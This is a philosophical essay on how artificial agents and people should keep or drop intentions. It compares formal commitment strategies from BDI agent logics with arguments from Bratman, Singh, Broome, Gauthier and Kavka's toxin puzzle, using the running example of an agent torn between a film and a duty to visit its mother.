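The condition need not be about a goal. Levesque and colleagues suggest an expiry date, for example. A designer could also choose "no duty requires me to be elsewhere", and the agent could then give up the film when it learned that it ought to visit its mother. But the designer would have to attach this condition to every intention that duties should be able to end, and the agent would have to believe, not merely suspect, that it had a duty elsewhere.

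In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues say it would be better to give the agent a changing set of priorities and let it drop a goal that conflicts with one of higher priority. Under this commitment strategy, an agent that ranked duties above plans could drop a plan that conflicted with a new duty, and the designer would not need to anticipate that duty in q.

### Three strategies for keeping an intention

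Cohen and Levesque build persistence into the definition of intention. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude, like belief, and add separate axioms about how an agent's present intentions constrain its future ones. This lets them describe agents that have the same kind of intentions but keep them for different lengths of time.

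Their logic represents the future as a tree, with a branch for each course of events open to the agent. Something is inevitable if it is true on every branch, and optional if it is true on at least one. The agent may be unsure which tree it is in, and it believes only what is true in all the trees it considers possible. The logic thus separates the agent's choice between actions from its ignorance of the facts.

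Let φ be what the agent intends to bring about, and let I stand for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ will eventually come true whatever happens. Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies.

- **Blind:** I → inevitable( I U BEL(φ) ). If the agent intends to see the film, then on every future branch it keeps this intention until it believes that it has seen it.
- **Single-minded:** I → inevitable( I U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) ) ). It keeps the intention until it believes that it has seen the film, or no longer believes that seeing it is an option.
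- **Open-minded:** I → inevitable( I U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) ) ). It keeps the intention until it believes that it has seen the film, or no longer has the goal of seeing it.

The symbol U is a weak "until", so the event after it may never happen. A blindly committed agent could therefore satisfy its formula by forever intending to see the film. Rao and Georgeff rule this out with a further axiom, I → inevitable ◇¬I, which requires every intention to end at some point.

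Doubt affects single-minded and fanatical agents differently. Suppose an agent hears a rumour that the cinema has burned down and does not know whether to believe it. The film is an option in some of the trees it considers possible but not in others, so the agent does not believe that the film is an option. A single-minded agent may now drop its intention. A fanatical agent must keep its goal, because it does not yet believe that it will never see the film. Rao and Georgeff say that a fanatical agent corresponds to a single-minded one whose beliefs are all true, but the match is inexact here, because an agent with only true beliefs can still be unsure about something.

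Two of Rao and Georgeff's other axioms change the effect of these strategies. One requires an agent to have whatever it intends as a goal, and the other requires it to believe that its goals are achievable. An open-minded agent that stops believing it can see the film must therefore give up that goal, and may then drop the intention.

Under the same axioms, an agent that intends to see the film must believe that seeing it is an option. A blindly committed agent must also keep the intention until it believes it has seen the film, so it cannot learn in the meantime that the cinema has burned down. The over-committed agent, which kept the film as a goal after observing that the cinema was closed, had a similar defect.

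Open-minded commitment, on the other hand, makes an intention no firmer than the corresponding goal. The axioms never let an intention outlast the goal, and an open-minded agent keeps the intention for as long as it has the goal, unless it comes to believe it has succeeded. How long the intention lasts therefore depends on how easily the agent's goals change. Rao and Georgeff leave this open, saying that they have dealt only with keeping intentions, not with forming them by deliberation or modifying them through reconsideration.

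### Events that release the agent

The table compares these strategies with persistent goals that have and lack an escape condition.

| Commitment | Believes it has succeeded | Believes success impossible | Loses the underlying goal | Acquires a conflicting obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | may drop | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Single-minded | may drop | may drop | keeps | keeps |
| Open-minded | may drop | may drop | may drop | keeps |
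| Fanatical | may drop | may drop | keeps | keeps |
| Relativized, q = a further goal | may drop | may drop | may drop | keeps |
| Relativized, q = no duty elsewhere | may drop | may drop | keeps | may drop |

The underlying goal is seeing the film for the open-minded agent, and the further goal that the film serves, such as spending an evening with a friend, for the agents with persistent goals. In the rows for blind and single-minded agents, "keeps" describes the commitment formula alone. The other axioms prevent these agents from losing the goal of seeing the film while they still intend to see it.

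None of Rao and Georgeff's three formulas contains an operator for obligations. A duty also can't release the agent from its intention by making the film impossible, because the agent can violate the duty, and the branch on which it sees the film remains in the tree. If an open-minded agent thinks about its duty to its mother and stops having the film as a goal, it can drop the intention because its goals have changed. If it learns of the duty but keeps the goal, it goes to the cinema. A duty can therefore release an agent only if it changes the goals on which the agent's commitment depends or if the designer has written the duty into q.

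In BOID, "open-minded" means that duties and wishes override plans, so the two meanings of the term lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent plans to see a film, still has that goal, and acquires a duty to visit its mother. It goes to the film if it is open-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense, and visits her if it is open-minded in the BOID sense. Suppose instead that no duty arises and the agent stops wanting to see the film, without wanting to do anything else. An agent that is open-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense may drop the plan. In a BOID agent, nothing conflicts with the plan, so the order of priority does not make the agent drop it.

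### Commitments shared with another person

When two agents make a joint commitment, one can abandon the other while still following the rules for an individual commitment. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers, A and B, who agree that A will lead the way until B knows how to get home. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, he believes the goal is impossible, so he can drop it and speed away. If B starts to recognise the streets, he believes they have succeeded, so he can pull over to enjoy the scenery while A drives on alone. Even two considerate drivers would have trouble, because each might misinterpret the other's turns and stops.

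Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint persistent goal differently. An agent that privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible drops it but becomes committed to making this known to both parties. It keeps this commitment until both believe this and each knows that the other does. If the agent had arranged to see the film with a friend and found the cinema closed, it would drop the goal of seeing the film and commit to telling the friend.

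Al had a separate obligation to tell Bob that he would not do Bob's task, whereas here the commitment to communicate follows from what it means to be jointly committed. A duty to visit one's mother still does not end the joint commitment unless q covers it. Even then, both parties must come to believe that q is false, which Levesque and colleagues describe as an agreement to dissolve the commitment.

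### Whether persistence leads to action

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent must eventually believe it has achieved what it intends. It keeps the intention until it believes this, and an axiom rules out keeping any intention forever. A single-minded agent also comes to believe it has succeeded if, until then, it continues to believe that success is possible. An open-minded agent does so if it keeps the goal until then. Under these conditions, any of the three agents actually succeeds if all its beliefs are true.

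These results are weaker than they look, as Rao and Georgeff acknowledge. The proof does not use the axiom that connects intentions with actions, so it would also hold for an agent that never acted intentionally. According to Creel, Menzel and Ioerger's *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Munindar Singh raised a similar objection in 1992 to a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's. Suppose an agent adopts the persistent goal that it will rain in the desert, never believes that it has rained there unless it has, and does not conclude that rain is impossible before giving up the goal. The theorem then implies that it will rain there, even if the agent does nothing.

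The agent has no control over the weather, but the theorem's assumptions exclude futures in which it waits for rain that never comes and never concludes that it won't come. A theory of intention should connect success with what the agent does, so Creel and colleagues add an assumption against endless procrastination. An agent with a persistent goal must at some point form a plan that it believes will achieve the goal, and believe that it is carrying the plan out, unless it comes to believe that the goal is impossible before dropping it.

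Rao and Georgeff make a similar repair for single-minded agents. They prove that such an agent will eventually believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and still holds the beliefs it expected to hold after them. For example, an agent that expects the cinema to be reachable after it catches the bus must still believe this once it has done so.

This version also avoids the Little Nell problem, in which an agent drops an intention because it believes that carrying it out will achieve its goal. For example, an agent that intends to catch the last bus might conclude that it will therefore catch it and no longer needs the intention. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the agent can infer only that it will succeed if it acts on its intentions, which gives it a reason to keep them.

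### Joe's trip to Mars

In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh (1991) objects that persistent goals are too hard to give up. His example is Joe, who intends to go to Mars but realises that he does not want to endure the training. Under the unrelativized definition, Joe must keep his intention because he has not been to Mars and does not believe that going is impossible.

Cohen and Levesque's escape condition does not help Joe if it refers to his reason for going. Singh supposes that Joe wanted to be mentioned in the history books as a pioneer of interplanetary travel, which he may still want after losing interest in the training. An open-minded Joe could drop the intention as soon as going to Mars stopped being one of his goals. Joe could also have included "the training is bearable" in the escape condition, if he had thought of the training when he formed the intention.

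Joe could allow for things he did not foresee by using a more general condition, such as intending to go to Mars as long as going is worthwhile. Singh argues that this condition is a tautology and leaves commitment without content, because any rational agent should intend something only while it is beneficial. An agent that followed it would have to check in every new situation whether its intention was still beneficial, so it would gain nothing from having decided in advance.

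Singh thinks that Cohen and Levesque's original conditions are special cases of this maxim, because there is no benefit in pursuing a goal that one has achieved or knows to be impossible. This seems unfair to the unrelativized definition, because a fanatical agent only has to monitor whether it has one of two beliefs, which takes less computation than estimating the value of its plan. And if Joe were fanatical, he would keep his intention when it was no longer worthwhile, so he would not be following the maxim.

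The argument is a stronger objection to escape conditions, and it applies directly to obligations. A designer could write "unless I have a duty to visit my mother" into the condition q, but the agent would then ignore every other duty. If the designer wrote "unless some duty matters more than the film", the agent would have to weigh the film against each duty that arose, and intentions were supposed to spare it that work.

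Singh instead proposes that commitment comes in degrees. When an agent adopts an intention, it sets its level of commitment equal to the utility it expects, and this level measures how much effort it is willing to make. It reconsiders only once it has put in well over that much effort or has tried all the easy, low-risk methods it knows. Someone committed to reaching the airport by six might hail several taxis, walk to a better spot, rent a car or ask a friend for a lift. They would not hijack a bus, because that would go far beyond their commitment. Joe could likewise reconsider once he found that every route to Mars involved training that took more effort than the trip was worth to him.

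The strength of the commitment affects how long the agent persists, but the intention is either present or absent. Intends(x, p) is true if Commits(x, p, c) is true for some level c greater than zero. On this account, a new obligation would not make the agent reconsider, since a duty to visit one's mother makes it no harder to reach the cinema. A designer could perhaps change this by counting a broken duty as part of the difficulty of going.

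Singh also concludes that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. This conflicts with a mixed strategy that Rao and Georgeff find particularly interesting, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Suppose such an agent intends to take a bus to the cinema and then stops wanting to see the film. It may drop its intention to see the film, but it must keep its intention to take the bus as long as it believes it can. To prevent this, the designer would need to make the intention to take the bus depend on the intention to see the film, as Cohen and Levesque's relativized goals do.

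### Repeated actions and several plans at once

Creel and colleagues report two further objections from Singh's 1992 paper. The first concerns repeated actions. An intention to act is a persistent goal of having just done the action, and an agent can't have a persistent goal that it believes is already achieved. So a lumberjack who has just swung his axe can't intend to swing it again straight away.

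Creel and colleagues reply by adding the expected outcome to the definition, on the grounds that agents intend actions for the sake of outcomes. The lumberjack's second swing should make a deeper cut than the first, so he is not trying to achieve something he has already done. Someone who rings an alarm twice wants the second ring to warn whoever is within earshot by then. This seems right for both examples, but it makes the definition depend on how specifically the outcome is described. If the outcome is described only as "the alarm has sounded", it is the same for both rings, and the problem returns.

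The other objection concerns agents with several plans. On the original definition, an agent carries out an intention only if it believes beforehand that the whole sequence of actions is about to happen. An agent that intends both to buy groceries and to see a film would have to know in advance exactly how it would interleave the steps. Creel and colleagues answer by distinguishing weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention is a commitment to bring something about, even without a full plan yet. A strong intention adds the belief that a particular plan is now under way and will work. The agent can hold weak intentions to do both and decide during the afternoon which to pursue next.

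The agent's commitment lies in its weak intentions. It can change its mind any number of times about whether its present plan will work without losing the underlying persistent goal. For example, an agent that misses the bus can give up its plan for getting to the cinema and still be committed to seeing the film.

### Commitment toward time

In all of these accounts, an agent can keep a commitment and still act too late. The formula for an intention refers only to something happening eventually, and the axiom against infinite deferral requires the intention to end but sets no deadline. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) argue that commitment toward a goal is only one dimension of commitment, and that an account must also cover when the agent will act.

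A household robot called Bobby illustrates the problem. The first version of Bobby sets out to buy beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean the house, and is about to start cleaning when someone else asks it to clear snow from a car. After the manufacturer updates the software, Bobby is asked to have dinner ready by seven. It leaves the shopping until just before the shop closes, is delayed by an open bridge and arrives too late. The final version has instructions to shop at two and cook at six, but it accepts a three-hour cleaning job at noon and misses the shopping.

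van Zee and colleagues suggest that the first Bobby might store its tasks in a stack and always work on the latest one. In that case it has not dropped any of them, and the beer is still somewhere near the bottom of the stack. A single-minded commitment to the beer would not have changed its behaviour, since it already has the intention and still believes that it can buy the beer. It needs a way of fitting its tasks into the day.

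The proposed remedy is to define an intention as a pair (a, t), an action a together with the time t at which the agent will perform it. A database stores these pairs alongside the agent's beliefs, and the agent remains committed to its intended actions as long as the database is coherent. For the database to be coherent, the agent must be able to regard all the intended actions as jointly possible at their appointed times. van Zee and colleagues give the example of Bobby having enough money to buy either food in the morning or cleaning equipment in the afternoon, but not both:

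◇₀do(food)₀ ∧ ◇₀do(equip)₁ ∧ ¬◇₀( do(food)₀ ∧ do(equip)₁ )

In this formula, ◇₀ means "it is possible at time 0", and the other subscripts give the time of each action. Each purchase is possible, but an intention to make both would be incoherent.

Dropping one intention can require an agent to drop others. If Bobby intends to buy food, it can assume it will have ingredients and form a further intention to cook. If it then learns it does not have enough money for the food, it must give up the intention to buy it, then the belief that it will be able to cook, and then the intention to cook. Van Zee and colleagues separate beliefs that depend on the agent's intentions from beliefs that do not, so that the agent can tell which ones to withdraw.

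*Simple-minded agents* allows more doubt than Rao and Georgeff's single-minded strategy does. An agent may intend an action without believing that the action's preconditions hold, as long as it does not believe that they fail. Bobby can therefore plan a dinner on the assumption that the guests are coming, and needs to drop the plan only if it finds out that they are not.

Coherence can also have unwelcome results. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, and could rob a bank at time 1. If there is no other way to afford both purchases, the database may imply that Bobby will rob the bank, however much Bobby wants to avoid this. Van Zee and colleagues acknowledge the problem. An obligation not to rob banks would not make these intentions incoherent, because the robbery would still be possible.

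Van Zee and colleagues treat new intentions in the opposite way to what a simple-minded agent needs. They assume that a separate reasoner, such as a planner, has already committed the agent to any new intention that reaches the database. The database must then accommodate that intention without revising the agent's beliefs, which can mean dropping older intentions. If the planner adopted the visit to the agent's mother as an intention for eight o'clock, the agent would have to drop its intention to see the film at eight. To make the agent simple-minded, the designer would have to apply the order of priority in the planner, so that a duty that conflicted with the film never became an intention.

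## Whether an earlier intention should outweigh a desire or an obligation

A designer can make an agent's intentions always override its obligations and desires by giving the intentions higher priority. Whether an agent ought to behave this way is a question about practical reason, which philosophers have debated mostly with regard to people. The main argument for firm intentions is Bratman's, which has four steps. A defence of simple-minded agents requires a fifth.

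1. An agent with limited time and limited powers of thought cannot deliberate afresh every time it acts.
2. It therefore does better if it settles some matters in advance, so that its later plans and other people's plans can build on them.
3. Plans help in this way only if the agent does not keep reopening them.
4. So an agent should, by default, leave a settled intention closed.
5. So when a settled intention conflicts with a desire or an obligation, the intention should win.

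Bratman defends the first four steps. The fifth goes further, because an agent can choose not to reconsider a question without believing that its earlier answer would still be right if it did.

### Leaving the question closed

Bratman imagines someone who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. At the theatre, the tickets turn out to cost more than expected, or on the way, the person hears about a string quartet playing the same evening. They can still see the play, so they don't have to reconsider, but either discovery gives them some reason to.

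The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report. It gives the agent's view of what is desirable on present information, and if that view turns out to be wrong, there is no general reason to act on it. On this account, an agent has no reason to stick to a decision beyond the reasons for making it. Bratman objects that this ignores the time and effort of reconsidering. The theatregoer may have to check each alternative against the dinner booking and the lift home that they arranged around the play. If they would switch to the quartet after reconsidering, but would gain too little to justify the effort, they can reasonably go to the play, even though they would reasonably have chosen the quartet if they had started from scratch.

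People can't work out these margins case by case, since that would take more deliberation. They rely on habits that determine which changes make them stop and think. Bratman therefore assesses the habit instead of the single decision. A habit is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on the person's rational desires is good enough, and someone who keeps a plan out of a reasonable habit is acting reasonably. The habit can also help in ways besides saving thought. People are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely drops arrangements. A writer can more easily justify the early sacrifices of writing a book if they know they won't use every distraction as an excuse to give it up.

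This seems right, and it applies to the agent that plans to see a film at eight and learns at half past six that it ought to visit its mother. The news does not make the film impossible. On Bratman's account, if the agent has a good habit of ignoring such news, it can go to the cinema without being irrational. But the agent never compared the film with the visit, so the film did not outweigh it.

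### Once the agent sees that the alternative is better

Suppose the agent does compare the two, and the visit is clearly better. J. J. C. Smart raised the corresponding problem for rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. A rule of keeping promises may have good consequences overall, even if breaking one particular promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good than keeping it. Someone who accepted the rule only for its consequences, and who can see that breaking it would be better here, has no obvious reason to keep it. Smart called obedience in such a case "superstitious rule-worship". An agent that keeps its plans only because the habit is beneficial has the same difficulty when it can see that keeping this plan is not beneficial.

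Bratman limits the argument. He holds that if it is obvious to someone that they would do better to reconsider, even allowing for the drawbacks of reconsidering, then they must reconsider, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement. The good habits apply only in less obvious cases. Edward McClennen, whom Bratman is answering, would not limit the argument this way. He thinks a policy that is beneficial overall can make it rational to stick to a plan even when the agent can see that abandoning it would now be better.

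In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman asks what force an intention still has once someone is reconsidering it. He thinks the usefulness of stable plans supports a presumption in favour of the earlier decision, at least if the person doesn't distrust the way they reached it. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the alternative, but it isn't a further reason for acting as intended. Treating it as one would usually be double counting, because the person's ranking of the options was already the basis for the intention. If they now rank an alternative strictly higher, that ranking normally defeats the presumption, and Bratman calls the policy of sticking to the intention anyway "prior policy worship".

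On this view, an intention that the agent has reopened can still decide the choice when neither option is better. Step 5 is a much stronger claim. A simple-minded agent keeps its plan over every conflicting duty, however much better it would be to do the duty.

A defender could reply that the order of priority was meant only to implement step 4. The procedure never weighs the film against the visit, and Broersen and colleagues allow the agent to reconsider, so a separate mechanism could decide when it should. I think this is the best reading of the design, but it requires the agent to set the film aside while it reconsiders. If the agent only ran the same procedure again with the film still among its prior intentions, it would choose the film again, and the designer would have built in step 5 without arguing for it.

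### Desires that change the agent's judgement

Keeping a plan against a clear present preference looks most sensible when the preference is a temptation. Bratman describes someone who likes wine with dinner and wants to work afterwards. They generally prefer one glass to two, because the second ruins the evening's work. But when offered the second glass at dinner, they briefly prefer to have two just this once. They know this will happen often, so they adopt a policy of drinking one glass. The puzzle is how they can rationally keep to the policy when they would rather have the second glass.

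Richard Holton's answer, in his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, relies on resolutions, which Ferrero (2012) describes in a review as intentions aimed at resisting temptation. Holton says that temptation often works "by corrupting one's judgement" and not simply by overcoming it (quoted in Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions*, 2016). A smoker who gives in may have come to think, by the time they light the cigarette, that one more will do no harm. Telling them to do whatever they judge best at the time would be useless, because the temptation has changed their judgement. Holton therefore treats a resolution not to smoke as a pair of intentions, one not to smoke and another not to let contrary inclinations deflect the first.

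Liberman objects that the second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first would be alone. If a craving can lead the smoker to believe that one cigarette is harmless, it can presumably also lead them to believe that the resolution was not meant for occasions like tonight. A third intention to protect the second would fail for the same reason.

Holton also uses resolutions to explain weakness of will, which he thinks is giving up an intention too readily. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* reports that he counts a change of intention as weak only if the person should not have made it in the circumstances, so he does not condemn every change of mind. Calling someone weak-willed therefore cannot show that they should have kept a plan, because the charge already assumes they should have.

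Liberman's objection leaves intact one part of Holton's case, which is that a judgement someone made before dinner may be more reliable than one they make with the bottle on the table. Bratman's limit on the argument for stability allows for this by making an exception for people who have a special reason to distrust their judgement. A simple-minded agent would do well here because its order of priority is fixed. If it intends not to smoke, no craving can make it smoke, however strong. But it would also ignore news of a better concert, even though a wish that comes from better information is not a temptation.

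Bratman uses expected regret to tell such cases apart. The diner knows they would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. A person who plans their life normally identifies with how they will see things later, so this knowledge can deprive the passing preference of its usual authority. But someone who abandons the play for the quartet has no reason to expect regret.

Bratman also argues from what he calls agential authority, an attitude's claim to represent where the person really stands. The one-glass policy organises many evenings, while the preference for a second glass concerns only this one. Because the policy does more to unify the person's life over time, it has the better claim to represent where they stand. Hinchman (2017) writes in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that Bratman at first stressed the practical need for stable intentions and only later based the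 condition about regret on this broader account.

Bratman developed the idea further in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, where he argues that the value of self-governance helps to ground norms of stability. A reply, *On self-governance over time* (2021), accepts this for requirements on a person's attitudes at a single time, such as intending the means to one's ends, but questions whether the reasoning extends to requirements that link attitudes at different times. If it does not, the case for stability has to rest on the practical benefits, and Smart's problem limits how much stability those benefits can justify.

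### Why a duty is different from a second glass of wine

Almost nothing in the argument about temptation applies to an ordinary duty. The preference for a second glass of wine fades by the morning, but the agent's duty to visit its mother usually does not, and an agent that breaks it may have to make up for it afterwards, perhaps with a phone call. In this example, the film is more like the wine than the visit is. Learning about a duty is also more likely to correct the agent's judgement than to corrupt it, because the agent now knows something relevant that it did not know when it chose the film.

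Bratman's test gives the same result. An agent that gave up the film for its mother would probably not regret it the next day, while an agent that went to the film might well regret going. The argument from authority supported the intention in the wine example, where the intention is a long-standing policy and its rival is a preference about a single evening. In the cinema example, the intention is about a single evening, and the duty may belong to a relationship that has shaped the agent's plans for years. If the agent cares about that relationship, the duty has the stronger claim to represent the agent. Otherwise, Bratman's account gives the duty no authority, because authority on that account depends only on the agent's own attitudes.

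The same limitation affects the practical argument. In 1992 Bratman assumed that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires, though he thought most of what he said was compatible with other views, such as one based on an objectively good life. Taken literally, this assumption means that a duty counts only to the extent that the agent wants to fulfil it or will suffer for breaking it. A less self-centred calculation would include the mother's evening too. But then a firm intention helps one person and harms another, since the agent avoids the trouble of rearranging its plans while its mother sits at home waiting. A diner who keeps to the one-glass policy, by contrast, both gives something up at dinner and gets the work done afterwards.

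A sense of duty can act like a temptation. Suppose someone decides on Sunday, after careful thought, to lend their brother no more money. They know that he will ring on Friday and they will feel obliged to help, but that by Saturday they will see they had no such obligation. The feeling is temporary, distorts their judgement and leads to regret, so they have good reason to hold to Sunday's decision. But in doing so they are resisting a false belief about what they owe. If the brother really had a claim on the money, the case would no longer resemble the one about the wine.

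Obligations should usually be able to reopen a plan and desires usually should not, though some desires are as lasting and well informed as any duty. This rough division matters to a designer who has to rank each kind of attitude as a whole. The argument from temptation supports ranking intentions above desires but not above obligations, so by itself it would favour an agent of the BOID type over a simple-minded one.

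### A trivial duty and a friend who is waiting

The BOID order also has an awkward consequence, which gives a defender of intentions a better example than the visit to the mother. Suppose the agent has told a neighbour that it will return a borrowed dish this evening, and remembers this on the way to the cinema. The neighbour does not need the dish until the weekend. To return it now, the agent would have to miss the film, cancel dinner and find another evening for both. A BOID agent gives up the film to return the dish, while a simple-minded agent sees the film and returns the dish late, which is surely what most people would do and most neighbours would want.

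By Bratman's argument, the agent could reasonably leave the question closed even if the duty would narrowly win on reflection, because reflecting and rearranging its plans would take more effort than they were worth. But his argument is about habits, and a habit of passing over small duties has to be judged across all the occasions on which it operates. Though each lapse may be trivial, nobody who knew about the habit would lend the agent another dish. Firm intentions make an agent more reliable to people who know its plans and depend on them, but less reliable to people whose claims arise later or who never heard of the plans.

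The defender's case is stronger when another person depends on the plan. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) retells a story from Hume about two farmers. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would each do better harvesting together than alone. You will help me if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, helping you will take effort and gain me nothing. If I always choose the act with the best consequences for me from that moment on, I won't help. You can foresee this, so you won't help me either, and we will both be worse off than if we had harvested together.

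Gauthier concludes that I would be deliberating badly. The best course I can choose as a whole is to assure you sincerely that I will help, and then to help. I can't choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because an assurance I already plan to break isn't sincere. He uses "assurance" for something that goes beyond a statement of intention but lacks the moral weight of a promise. My later self-interest is a desire in the BOID architecture, so this is an argument for letting an earlier intention override a desire.

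*A Hybrid View of Commitment* (Alonso 2024) uses the same two farmers to show that an intention gives others little to rely on without reasons behind it. Suppose each farmer had come to intend, for no reason, to help the other, and each knew this about the other. Neither could rely on the other's intention, because each would expect the other to drop it after thinking it over. Each needs to know that the other sees strong reasons to help.

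Alonso thinks that a commitment consists of an intention together with reasons that the agent endorses as strong enough to defeat various competing reasons, and that it comes in degrees. For example, someone sitting in a coffee shop starts doodling for no reason. If a pleasant neighbour comes in, they stop at once to talk to him, as they would for almost any other reason. If an obnoxious neighbour comes in instead, doodling helps them avoid him, so they continue even when their spouse suggests leaving to run an errand. Their intention is firmer because they now have a reason for it. Similarly, a person who planned an evening run for their health may reasonably go to a bar instead after a stressful day. They would be more likely to go running if they had promised to run with a friend, or if someone had offered them a large sum to complete the run.

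Someone might object that Alonso underrates arbitrary decisions, but Alonso can explain why some are worth keeping. People often have to pick between options they find equally good, and a plan they picked for no reason can be well worth keeping once they have bought the tickets. The tickets are then a reason, like the obnoxious neighbour, and Alonso can count them as one.

If this is right, an order of priority is the wrong way to make an agent keep to its intentions. When a friend is already waiting in the foyer, the agent has good reason to go to the film even though its mother is expecting it, because the friend's evening would otherwise be wasted and the friend came because of something the agent said. A designer could represent these reasons as an obligation to the friend and let the agent weigh it against its obligation to its mother. A simple-minded agent doesn't make this comparison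 and goes to the film whether or not the friend is waiting.

### Deciding does not create a reason

An agent asked why it did not visit its mother might point more directly to its intention and say that it had already decided to go to the cinema. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons*, argues that this answer gives no reason at all. Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you decide to do it. If your intention were a reason, the balance of reasons would now favour the act, so you ought to do it. But deciding to do something can't by itself make it something you ought to do. Broome calls this the bootstrapping objection and credits it to Bratman, who suspects that the same problem threatens any view on which intentions are stable by nature.

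In a passage that Alonso discusses, R. Jay Wallace imagines someone who resolves in a spiteful mood to burn their roommate's books, without thinking this justified in any way. Wallace suggests that if they ask themselves why they are doing it, they can at least answer that they have resolved to. Alonso disagrees. The resolution explains what they are doing but does not justify it, because a person can resolve to do something for no reason, just as they can want something for no reason.

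But there is clearly something wrong with an agent that intends to see a film, knows that it must take the bus to get there, and does not intend to take the bus. According to Broome, this is because rationality requires attitudes to fit together. Let I(e) mean that the agent intends an end, I(m) that it intends what it believes to be a necessary means, and R "rationality requires that". There are two ways to write the requirement.

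- **Narrow scope:** I(e) → R( I(m) ). If the agent intends the end, it is under a requirement to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** R( I(e) → I(m) ). The agent is under a requirement not to combine intending the end with failing to intend the means.

Under the narrow version, the agent could generate a requirement to take the bus just by deciding to see the film, which again looks like bootstrapping. Way explains in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that under the wide version, the agent can comply either by intending to take the bus or by giving up the film. Broome regards such requirements as strict but relative. They govern how one attitude relates to another and do not justify what the agent intends.

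The requirement of consistency works in the same way. An agent that intends both to see the film and to visit its mother at the same hour can become consistent by dropping either intention. Already intending to see the film is therefore a poor reason to neglect the duty. It shows only that the agent would be inconsistent if it added the visit and changed nothing else, and the agent could drop the film instead. Consistency does not favour the duty either, since an agent that goes to the film, knows that it has broken a duty and phones to apologise has consistent intentions. Whether and why its choice was wrong depends on what it owed its mother.

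The agent can still cite facts that its decision brought about, such as a ticket it cannot return, and whatever made the film worth seeing to begin with. *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (2020) argues that a person's reasons for taking the means to an end come from the independent values that support the end, so the intention does not have to supply them. In the cinema example, the duty would have to outweigh the pleasure of the film and the wasted ticket, but not the decision itself.

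Not everyone accepts the bootstrapping objection. Brunero describes the main positions in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*. Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard think that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think that an intention can make a difference only as a tie-breaker, when a person has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. Brunero offers a new version of the objection against both views. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version of the objection fails.

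Showing that intentions provide reasons of their own would do little to justify a simple-minded agent. Someone would still have to show that such a reason outweighs every obligation the agent might come to have, whatever the intention, and nobody in this debate needs to claim that much. If intentions only break ties, they cannot override a duty that clearly outweighs the plan.

### Drinking the toxin

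One more argument could rescue the fifth step. Perhaps the benefit of having an intention can be great enough to justify carrying it out, even when the act itself has no merit. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, devised an example in which the benefit comes entirely from having the intention.

A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money.

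The money is harder to win than it looks. If you plan to take the money and then change your mind, you do not intend to drink the toxin. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or signing an agreement to give all your money to your least favourite political party if you do not drink. You have to form the intention while knowing that by the afternoon you will have no reason to act on it and a good reason not to.

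Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control, because our reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, much as our evidence constrains what we can believe. In this case, you have strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin*, the view that an ordinary rational agent could not form this intention just by deciding to is widely, though not universally, held.

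Gauthier thinks a rational agent could form the intention to drink the toxin, and would then drink it. He judges ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when they use them, counting the actions each way makes possible as well as those it recommends. Someone who decides every act by its consequences from that moment on cannot intend to drink, so they never get the million. Someone who can commit themselves gets the million and a day of illness, which is a better life by their own standards. Gauthier offers a comparison for those who find this mad. Suppose you could convince the billionaire by having yourself tied down overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that would release the toxin in the morning. Most people would think a miserable night and a day's illness worth a million dollars. Making up your mind to drink, and then drinking, gets you the same money without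 the miserable night.

McClennen reaches the same answer by treating the puzzle as a problem of coordination between you tonight and you tomorrow. He argues that Bratman ought to drink as well, since Bratman values stable plans for this kind of coordination.

Bratman denies that it is rational to drink the toxin. His argument for keeping plans stable does not apply when abandoning the plan is obviously better, and by the afternoon it will be obvious to you that drinking would only make you ill. He accepts that plans bring benefits beyond saving thought, but denies that these benefits can justify an act once they no longer depend on it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, similarly denies that the rationality of forming the intention carries over to drinking, and Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's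 solutions.

Gauthier has the stronger argument about what kind of person ends up richer. Bratman seems right about what to do in the afternoon, because Gauthier's comparison with the time lock overlooks the difficulty that a person who has made up their mind, unlike one who is tied down, still has to decide in the morning to pick up the vial.

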